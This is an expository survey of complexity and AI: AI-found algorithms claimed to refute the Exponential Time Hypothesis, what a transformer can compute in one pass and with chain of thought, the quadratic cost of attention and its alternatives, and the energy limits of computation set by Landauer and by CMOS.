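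Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which sources of data count. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of any learning system to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, a neural network that does badly on disguised codes may do well on speech.

There is also direct evidence against the assumption. Language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance, so at least one human behaviour, writing, is not among the hard sources. Others might be, such as the thinking behind a scientific discovery, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that they are learnable. Someone who thinks they are not will need an argument about those behaviours specifically.

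### The claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, a method for 3-SAT might take much less than exponential time. A method that takes 2^√n steps for n variables, for example, would still be slow, but with 10,000 variables it would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no such method exists. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The stronger version, SETH, states that no method can cut the exponent of 2^n by a fixed percentage, for example to 2^(0.99n), once the formula's clauses are long enough.

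Researchers used ETH to prove conditional lower bounds, which are limits on how fast a task can be done that hold if a conjecture is true. They translate 3-SAT formulas into problems of similar size in another area, such as map colouring. A fast enough method for colouring maps would then solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved ETH. Both papers describe an algorithm that solves 3-SAT and even counts the solutions (the worked example has six). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

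2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

where the O means "up to a constant factor". The ratio of log log n to √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Whatever value of c we choose, the exponent therefore falls below cn for large enough formulas, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so it falls too.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's method turns the counting task into a network of K nodes, where every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and every node has a table of numbers. Roughly, each table checks part of the formula, and the shared strings keep the parts consistent. The count is the sum, over all possible strings, of the product of the tables' entries. To avoid going through all the strings, the algorithm rewrites the consistency checks as a sum of positive and negative terms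 that each take less computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Each level of this construction squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the number of nodes to the fourth power. If one version needs 16 nodes, halving its exponent takes 65,536 nodes, halving it again takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a third halving takes about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. The √(log n) in the running time comes from this tradeoff.

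Both companies also published versions of their proofs in Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a long-running blog by two computer scientists, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Lean catches errors in deduction, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, including that it measures running time correctly.

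Impagliazzo and Paturi are working with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH for years, to help organise an independent review of the claims. In an AFP interview carried by The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it. The University of California San Diego described the review on 19 November. Eurasia Review's early December account mentions no verdict and warns that taking part in the review's public forum doesn't certify the result.

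Other evidence suggests that the refutation is correct. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simplified proofs within days, and on 25 November a preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave another argument against ETH. The Computational Complexity post considered it safe to assume that ETH was false, although its author had not checked the proof. Brunner and colleagues treat the refutation as a fact, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, adds the condition "if the reported bounds hold".

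### What survives

P versus NP is still open. The new running time grows faster than every fixed power of n, so the algorithms don't show that 3-SAT is in P. In November 2026 both companies also claimed to have proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this result concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate certain polynomials. Deciding whether a short tour exists doesn't require calculating such a polynomial, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP either.

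The loss of ETH at first put the research that assumed it in doubt. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on lower bounds that assume ETH, told *WIRED* that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues found that much of this work survives with the small change of replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. In its 3-SAT form, SH states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.01.

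Lower bounds carry over from SH much as they did from ETH. Suppose a translation turns a formula of size s into a flat road network of size s², and the question is whether a round trip visits every junction exactly once. A method that took 2^(L^0.4) steps on a network of size L would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which SH excludes. Some of the results are:

| Problem | Running time excluded by ETH | Running time excluded by SH |
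| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Round trip through a flat network of n points | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^0.49) |
| k × k Clique | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^0.99) |

Here o(n) stands for any exponent whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. The numbers 0.99 and 0.49 stand for any fixed powers below 1 and ½, respectively.

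In the last row, k × k Clique, a lower bound is lost. The problem is to pick one point from each of k rows of k points so that every pair of chosen points is connected. Trying every combination takes k^k steps, and ETH implied that no method does much better. SH does not rule out a method that takes 2^k steps. For k = 100, k^k is 1e200 and 2^k is about 1e30. Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the old bound as a new hypothesis. Molter recovers other bounds from an older assumption about how hard it is to find k points in a network that are all connected to each other. The new algorithms are not known to contradict that assumption.

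### Crossover at an impossible size

An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower on every input anyone will ever have. We can roughly estimate the crossover point, the input size above which the new algorithms beat the best older method, by assuming that the hidden constant in their running time is 1 and that logarithms are to base 2. Their running time is then about 2^(0.97n) for a million variables, 2^(0.75n) for 2^64 variables and 2^(0.50n) for 2^256. The best older method runs in 1.307^n, or about 2^(0.39n). The new algorithms would match it at around 2^560 variables, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

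The constants are much worse than 1. Majdoddin calculated that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, needs about 2^33,858 clauses to win on formulas with one clause per variable. His improvements reduce this to about 2^420, or 3e126. For 3-SAT formulas in general, his improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting for formulas with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

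Majdoddin is the sole author of this preprint and wrote it with Anthropic's Claude models, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, separate calculations by Szeider and Tulsyan agree with parts of his, and the rough estimate above leads to the same practical conclusion. He also argues that better constants won't close the gap. He proved that, in his cost model, no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can be faster on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical algorithm would need a new idea. Even past the crossover point, the faster method would take far too many steps to be practical, since 39% of 2^560 is an enormous exponent.

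Algorithms can improve in practice without contradicting hardness hypotheses such as ETH. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) studies the problem of finding the smallest connected set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one in the set. Among methods that need little memory, it cuts the proven running time for n points from about 1.8619^n to 1.6991^n. Both bounds are exponential, so the result is compatible with ETH, but for 100 points the new bound is about 9,400 times lower. Industrial SAT solvers also improved enormously while nearly everyone believed ETH.

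A conditional lower bound is therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. It depends on a conjecture, and people believed ETH largely because they had failed to find a better algorithm. Such failure is weaker evidence now that AI systems search for algorithms too. But a conjecture about growth rates can be wrong without any task becoming easier in practice, and Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P equals NP could have no practical effect, because the algorithm might be too slow to use.

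Such results may not all be harmless. Williams thinks the new methods could make computing much more efficient in many areas. Basu and Sabin also report that the theorist Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back important results in cryptography, although no AI has publicly broken a widely used cipher. To find out whether a disproved conjecture matters in practice, we have to compare the crossover point with the input sizes people use. The same applies to SETH, which researchers had used to argue that a transformer's attention can't be calculated much faster than it is now.

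## What a transformer can compute, and at what cost

A limit on transformers would affect most current AI, even if other designs could avoid it. Theorists have studied what a transformer can compute before it produces its next token, and how quickly the computing resources it needs grow as the text gets longer.

### A fixed number of steps

In each layer of a transformer, attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. A model with 100 layers uses all 100 once, whether the prompt is ten words or ten volumes long. A longer text means more work in each layer, but chips can do that work for all positions at once, so the number of successive steps stays the same. By contrast, an ordinary program can repeat a loop as often as the input requires.

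Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists n swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". Following the ball one swap at a time takes n steps. A quicker method is to merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with n, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

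Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve at every input length n, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of n. Each gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, where k can differ between gates. Two layers of such gates can tell whether a list of any length contains an odd number of 1s. In the first layer, one gate tests for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on. The final gate outputs 1 if more odd-numbered than even-numbered tests are positive.

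*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass through a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. Roughly, a circuit of fixed depth can do each layer's arithmetic, so a fixed number of layers also needs only a fixed depth. The proof uses a "uniform" version of TC0, in which one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for every input length. Without that condition, the circuits could have the answers to undecidable questions built into them.

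Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. This is realistic, since chips usually work with 32 bits or fewer. Earlier proofs had assumed unlimited precision, which lets a single number store a whole text, to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the TC0 limit holds even if the number of bits grows as a fixed power of n. At n² bits, each number in a million-token calculation would have a trillion bits, so no practical increase in precision would lift the limit.

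### What one pass probably can't do

Chiang's example of a task outside TC0 is evaluating logical formulas such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1), which evaluates to true. A transformer can check in one pass whether the brackets match, but it can't evaluate every formula in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The cup problem is equally hard, by a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s.

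Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit applies only to long enough inputs. For some problems, those inputs would have to be very long. If each round of merging swaps took five layers, a 100-layer model would have room for 20 rounds, which is enough for a million swaps. Training might not find this method even though the architecture could carry it out. Other tasks on their list look harder to shorten, such as testing whether a set of if-then rules is consistent, where each conclusion may depend on a chain of thousands of earlier ones.

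*Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of task, in human working time, at which models succeed half the time when they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. This rose from about 0.05 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to about three minutes for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The interval for GPT-5.5 is wide, from 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because some tasks that take people a long time suit language models. Even at the low end, models have become much better at answering immediately, although the theoretical limit on what a single pass can compute has not changed.

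Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, designers can't simply remove those limits, because training on trillions of tokens depends on processing many positions at once.

### Writing out the steps

The theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. In a chain of thought, the model generates text before it answers, and each new token takes another pass through all the layers with the earlier tokens as input. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. In each pass, it then only has to look up the last position and the next swap, so n swaps take about n tokens.

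The same trick works for any circuit. The model writes the output of one gate per token, and attention retrieves the inputs for the next gate from the text so far. A computation with T gates therefore takes about T tokens.

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved more exact results for transformers with small changes to how they rescale their numbers. For a prompt of n tokens, about log n extra tokens add very little computing power. With a number of extra tokens proportional to n, a transformer can solve any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups. If the number of extra tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. For a million-token prompt, log n is about 20 and n² is a trillion.

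The TC0 result therefore limits a model that answers at once, and developers already build models that write out reasoning steps first. Writing those steps takes time because a model can read its prompt in parallel but must generate its output one token at a time, as Epoch AI explains. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning would take nearly three hours. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will teach a model which steps to write.

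### Why attention grows with the square of the length

For each token, attention calculates three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score. The output for token i is an average of the values v, in which a higher score counts exponentially more:

output for token i = (sum over j of e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) × vⱼ) / (sum over j of e^(qᵢ·kⱼ))

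If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 79% and the others get about 11% each. In a language model, j runs over the tokens up to and including i, so a text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to score. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens has about five billion. Every layer repeats this calculation in several parallel units called heads.

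The cost of the rest of the network grows only in proportion to n. The effect of a tenfold longer input therefore depends on the starting length. For a network with the shape of the smallest Llama 2, the formulas from the opening section give these totals for one forward pass:

| Tokens | Attention (FLOP) | Everything else (FLOP) | Total compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.6e11 | 1.4e13 | – |
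| 10,000 | 2.6e13 | 1.4e14 | 12 times |
| 100,000 | 2.6e15 | 1.4e15 | 24 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6e17 | 1.4e16 | 69 times |

Attention overtakes everything else at about 53,000 tokens.

When the model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, but it still has to score each new token against every earlier one. The memory and the time per token therefore both grow with the length of the text. *You don't need long context* (2026) measured this for open models on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and found that the time per token roughly doubled for several of them over the range of lengths tested.

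### Could a cleverer method avoid the square?

The orthogonal-vectors problem provides the main evidence that no method can give the same output as pair-by-pair attention in fewer steps. Given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to determine whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same place, as with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. The orthogonal-vectors conjecture states that no method can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or n to any other fixed power below 2, even if the length of the vectors is just a large enough multiple of log n.

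A fast method for attention would refute this conjecture. We can use the first list as queries and the second list, with its 0s and 1s swapped, as keys. A pair's score is then the number of positions where the query has a 1 and the original second vector has a 0. This equals the total number of 1s in the query exactly when the two vectors are orthogonal, so each query's highest score is enough to tell whether it is orthogonal to any vector in the second list.

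Attention gives an average instead of a maximum, but multiplying the queries by a large number makes the best match dominate. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, calculate how large this number must be. If the keys are also used as the values, multiplying the output by the original query gives an average score. With a million keys and a multiplier of 160, this average is within 0.09 of the highest score. The scores are whole numbers, so rounding the average gives the maximum.

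Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved in 2022 that computing attention, even approximately, takes about n² steps if the length of the queries and keys grows faster than log n. Alman and Song showed in 2023 that when this length is proportional to log n, the number of steps depends on the size of the entries. If the entries are much smaller than √(log n), the weights are fairly even, and a method that takes little more than n steps can approximate the weighted average accurately. Once the entries reach the order of √(log n), attention can single out one key among many, and the approximation again takes about n² steps.

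These results rested on SETH, the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The link is a way to turn a logical formula into lists of vectors. Split the formula's variables into two halves, and for each setting of one half, write a 1 for every clause that this setting leaves unsatisfied. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives this example:

(x1 or y1) and (not-x1 or y2) and (x2 or not-y1)

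Setting x1 false and x2 true gives the vector (1, 0, 0), since only the first clause is still unsatisfied. Setting y1 true and y2 false gives (0, 1, 1). The vectors are orthogonal, so the two settings together satisfy every clause. A formula with 60 variables becomes two lists of 2^30 vectors, and comparing all pairs takes 2^60 steps. An n^1.9-step method for orthogonal vectors would take only 2^57, and SETH rules out such a saving for formulas in general.

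### After the refutation of ETH

If the claimed refutations of ETH are correct, SETH is also false, and the attention bounds lose their original premise. The bounds still hold if we assume the orthogonal-vectors conjecture directly, and Huang and Chen point out that the proofs already go through orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the conjecture is still open and that the new algorithms aren't known to refute it. The reduction from satisfiability turns formulas into lists of vectors, but an arbitrary list of vectors need not come from a formula that the new algorithms can solve.

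However, the conjecture has lost one of the main reasons for believing it, and a related conjecture now appears to be false. Chukhin mentions that Alman and Vassilevska Williams announced a method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero, that takes n^1.9992 steps. Theorists had conjectured that n² was essentially the best possible. For a million numbers, the new method saves about 1% of the steps if we ignore constant factors. A similar refutation for orthogonal vectors might not make a chatbot any cheaper to run.

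Some other support remains. Chukhin proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that fixed-depth circuits need nearly n² gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. These circuits can't count, so they are much weaker than an ordinary computer. Brunner and colleagues note that a relative of SETH, for formulas with clauses of unlimited length, is still open. This hypothesis would still rule out a fast method that also handles very long vectors, because the translation into vectors works for clauses of any length. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a hypothesis that would have a similar effect for vectors slightly longer than (log n)², but it is too new to add much support.

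Real models have queries and keys of fixed length, and Huang and Chen found a faster method for this case. For length 2 or 3, it takes little more than n steps, and for length 4 or 5, about n^(4/3). The advantage shrinks quickly as the length increases. The smallest Llama 2 uses length 128, for which their formula gives n^1.97. At a million tokens, this would be about 1.5 times fewer steps than n², and the factors that the formula leaves out would probably cancel the gain.

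All of these bounds apply to methods that accurately reproduce softmax attention, the formula above, on every possible input. They don't rule out replacing it with a different calculation.

### What Epoch AI measured

Companies rarely disclose what kind of attention their models use, but response times contain some clues. In a September 2026 report by Jason Li, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 took to produce their first token. This time mostly reflects the reading of the prompt if the prompt is long. The prompts ranged from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with reasoning switched off. Each contained a new 16-digit number near the start, so that the companies' servers couldn't reuse their work on an earlier prompt. Li sent the different lengths in random order and fitted this curve to the results:

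seconds to first token = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and γ measures the quadratic part.

| Model | γ (95% interval) | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 | At 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.8 to 9.1 | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0 to 13.0 | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

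Growth for the GPT models clearly has a quadratic part, while Sonnet's is close to linear. Epoch AI describes Opus as consistent with linear growth, but the Opus measurements were so noisy that the interval also includes Terra's value. Two other ways of accounting for server delays gave similar curves.

The fitted curves give about 11 seconds for both Terra and Sonnet at 850,000 tokens, so a near-linear model isn't necessarily faster today. If the curves held far beyond the measured range, Terra would take 14 minutes at 10 million tokens and Sonnet just over two. OpenAI already doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

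Epoch AI infers that the two companies chose different architectures. This is plausible, but response time doesn't measure computation directly, and Anthropic could also get a straighter line by assigning more chips to longer prompts. Later measurements suggest that OpenAI's models may be changing too. GPT-6 Astra still has a large quadratic part, but γ is 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. Compared with GPT-6 Sol, it is a second slower at 50,000 tokens and about two seconds faster at 850,000.

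### What the alternatives give up

Linear attention, in its simplest form, removes the exponential. The output for a query q becomes the sum of (q·kⱼ) × vⱼ over all earlier tokens, which equals q multiplied by the sum of all kⱼ × vⱼ. That second sum doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep a running total instead of returning to earlier tokens. The computation needed for reading then grows in proportion to n, and the memory stays the same size.

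The drawback is that the stored items interfere with each other. Suppose we store the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1). The running total is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If we add the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the total becomes (11, 15), and the same query returns 11. Softmax attention, with its scores multiplied by 20, would return 5.002.

Keys with 128 components can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so one head can store at most 128 values without interference. The difficulty is retrieving a value cleanly, since storage space is a much looser limit. With 16-bit numbers, the running totals of a linear-attention model shaped like the smallest Llama 2 would have enough bits for about 18 million arbitrary tokens.

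State-space models also keep a memory of fixed size. At each token they shrink the old contents and add something new. If the shrinking factor is 0.99, only 0.004% of an item remains after 1,000 tokens. Newer designs such as Mamba vary the factor with the input, so they can keep some items for longer. But the model has to select what to keep before it receives the question, so it may have discarded an account number on page 3 of a contract by the time a question about it comes after page 300. In 2024 Jelassi and colleagues showed that this fixed memory makes state-space models worse than transformers at copying long texts and looking things up in them.

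Sparse attention keeps every key and value but uses only some of them for each token. Using 2,000 of a million earlier tokens avoids 99.8% of the main calculation. Choosing those 2,000 usually requires a comparison with all million that takes less computation than full attention, so a smaller quadratic part remains. Recall is exact if the right token is selected but can fail completely otherwise. Sliding-window attention uses only the most recent tokens. Older tokens can affect the output only indirectly, through information passed to later tokens in lower layers.

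Many developers combine these methods. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The full-attention layers preserve exact recall, and having fewer of them cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. Because that part grows with the square of the text's length, the same amount of full-attention computation can handle text only twice as long. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones.

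Developers can also keep the architecture and shorten the text. OpenAI's coding tool Codex by default condenses its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens. *You don't need long context* reports that frequent condensing reduces leading models' accuracy little or not at all on a broad range of long tasks. It also observes that designs with constant compute per token have been proposed repeatedly but have never fully caught on. A summary can omit details, so a task that depends on one exact line of an old file still requires a long context or a way to reopen the file.

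## The energy cost of computation

Complexity theory sets a lower bound on the number of steps a computation needs. Some of those steps erase information, which releases heat, so physics sets a minimum on the energy they use. Chips in 2026 use roughly 100,000 times this minimum or more, so in practice the minimum matters less than how close silicon can get to it and how much energy people can supply.

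### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. The usual illustration stores the bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box at room temperature. A partition divides the box in half. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. Erasing the bit requires one procedure that leaves the molecule on the left wherever it started:

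1. Remove the partition. The molecule now wanders through the whole box, and no trace of the bit remains.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.
3. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of kT/V. Here V is the volume, T the temperature above absolute zero and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up this pressure while the volume halves gives a total work of kT ln 2.
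4. The temperature hasn't changed, so the molecule has the same average energy as before. All the work has left the box as heat.

At 300 K (27°C), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9e-21 joules. One joule, the energy a one-watt lamp uses in a second, is therefore enough for at most 3.5e20 erasures.

If we knew that the molecule was on the right, we could slide it over without releasing any heat, but that procedure would fail for a molecule on the left. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, proves that every procedure that works for both must satisfy

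e^(−D₀/kT) + e^(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1

where D₀ and D₁ are the average heat released when the bit starts as 0 and as 1. Suppose we tune the procedure so that erasing a 0 releases only 0.11 kT. Erasing a 1 then releases at least 2.3 kT. The average for equally likely bits is 1.2 kT, which is worse than the 0.69 kT of the piston. If 90% of the bits are 0, however, the average is only 0.33 kT, so predictable bits take less energy to erase.

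An essay in *Inference* traces many of the problems in the standard derivations to a misuse of Boltzmann's formula for entropy. Myrvold agrees that the literature is "a bit of a mess", but he states the assumptions of his own proof, mainly that the surroundings are in thermal equilibrium and start out uncorrelated with the memory. Experiments also support the limit. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) mentions a 2012 test of the original limit and a 2018 test of a quantum version.

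### How many bits an operation erases

Converting the Landauer limit into a limit on FLOP requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about 10 for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two such numbers and returns one, which erases 8 bits, and the remainder allows for intermediate results. This gives a limit of about 3e19 FLOP per joule.

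An actual multiplier erases far more information, because nearly every gate discards some. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that most processors discard up to one bit per gate in each clock cycle.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) lists common designs for 8-bit whole-number multipliers, with 33 to 384 gates. The lowest count is hard to believe because that design is listed with only 168 transistors, and even a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300. The Braun multiplier's count of 344 gates is easier to check. It uses 64 AND gates to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, and 56 adders of five gates each to sum the results.

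With 344 erasures per multiplication, the limit falls to about 1e18 multiplications per joule, 34 times lower than with 10. A circuit could get close to 10 erasures by running its intermediate steps backwards instead of erasing their results, but its internal steps would then be reversible. Forethought's figure is therefore too optimistic for what the note calls "non-reversible computing".

Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 4 K takes 75 times less energy than at room temperature, but Hamerly and colleagues point out that this gain cancels out, because a refrigerator has to release at least 75 joules into the room for every joule it removes from the chip.

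### How far silicon can go

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitances. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. They modelled the energy of one 4-bit operation as

energy = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

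The second term matters because wires probably account for most of the energy that chips use today. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off, was negligible in the calculations as long as the voltage wasn't too low.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | The Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
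| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier with 300 transistors, a tenth of them active, up to one with ten times the circuitry and little saving from inactivity |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| Capacitance per metre | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F | Between a tenfold improvement and none |
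| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use about 5e-17 joules. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7e15 four-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

A multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so dividing the estimated limit for 4-bit operations by 16 gives a limit of 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4e12 per joule, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

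We can update this with NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Rubin, the chip two generations after the H100. The datasheet doesn't list the chip's power, but its performance projections are based on 1,800 watts. The speeds below are for dense calculations. The advertised 5e16 four-bit operations per second is a "sparse" figure, which applies only when the chip can skip part of the work.

| Precision | Rubin, operations per second | Per joule | CMOS limit per joule | Headroom |
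| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 3.5e16 | 1.9e13 | 4.7e15 | 240 |
| 8 bits | 1.75e16 | 9.7e12 | 1.2e15 | 120 |
| 16 bits | 4e15 | 2.2e12 | 2.9e14 | 130 |

Rubin does only about 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at 16 bits, and about 3.4 times as many at 8 bits. On Rubin itself, using 4 bits instead of 16 gives nearly nine times as many operations per joule. Shorter numbers have therefore contributed much of the recent progress, and few bits are left to remove. A whole data centre is slightly less efficient than its chips. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubins into a 100-megawatt site, which works out at 1.4e13 four-bit operations per joule.

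Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If efficiency can still improve by a factor of 120 to 240, it would reach that limit in about 20 years at this rate.

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, Frank and Edwards (2023) think the limit is much closer. They estimate that the energy of a logic signal can fall only about tenfold. The industry's roadmap projects a twofold improvement by 2037, and they expect perhaps another fourfold before random thermal motion interferes with the transistors. Their estimate assumes that wires and connections will keep multiplying the energy of a single transistor by 30 to 40, as they do now. Ho and colleagues allow that overhead to shrink. In the middle of their ranges, wires are a fifth as long as today's and the voltage is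 about a third of today's.

If Frank and Edwards are right about signals, most of a 200-fold gain would have to come from using less circuitry per operation. This has some precedent. They calculate that leading supercomputers became about 42,000 times more efficient between 1997 and 2022, with better devices and better architecture each contributing a factor of about 200. Still, a 200-fold gain looks optimistic for conventional silicon.

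### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An operation whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs is logically reversible and has no minimum energy requirement. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives the example of swapping two bits.

An AND gate can be made reversible by keeping its inputs. The reversible gate takes three bits, a, b and c, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, it ends as "a and b", and repeating the operation restores it to 0. A computer built from such gates can do any calculation, but it accumulates intermediate results that an ordinary computer would erase. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to remove them by running the calculation, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running everything backwards. This doubles the number of steps and requires enough memory for the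 whole history.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* argues that general conversions of this kind require too many resources. A computer with limited memory eventually has to erase something, so extra storage only delays the energy use. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, add that blank memory is also a resource, and that leaving out the energy needed to prepare it can make the efficiency look unlimited.

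Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also avoids wasting it. In a conventional chip, a wire connects abruptly to a fixed voltage, and each cycle of charging and discharging turns an energy of CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually. If each ramp takes a time t that is much longer than RC, with R the resistance, the loss per ramp is about

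CV² × RC/t

With ramps a hundred times longer than RC, a full cycle loses 2% of CV². The rest returns to the power supply, which has to store it for the next cycle. Frank and Edwards describe a supply circuit that lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle in simulations with a simple load.

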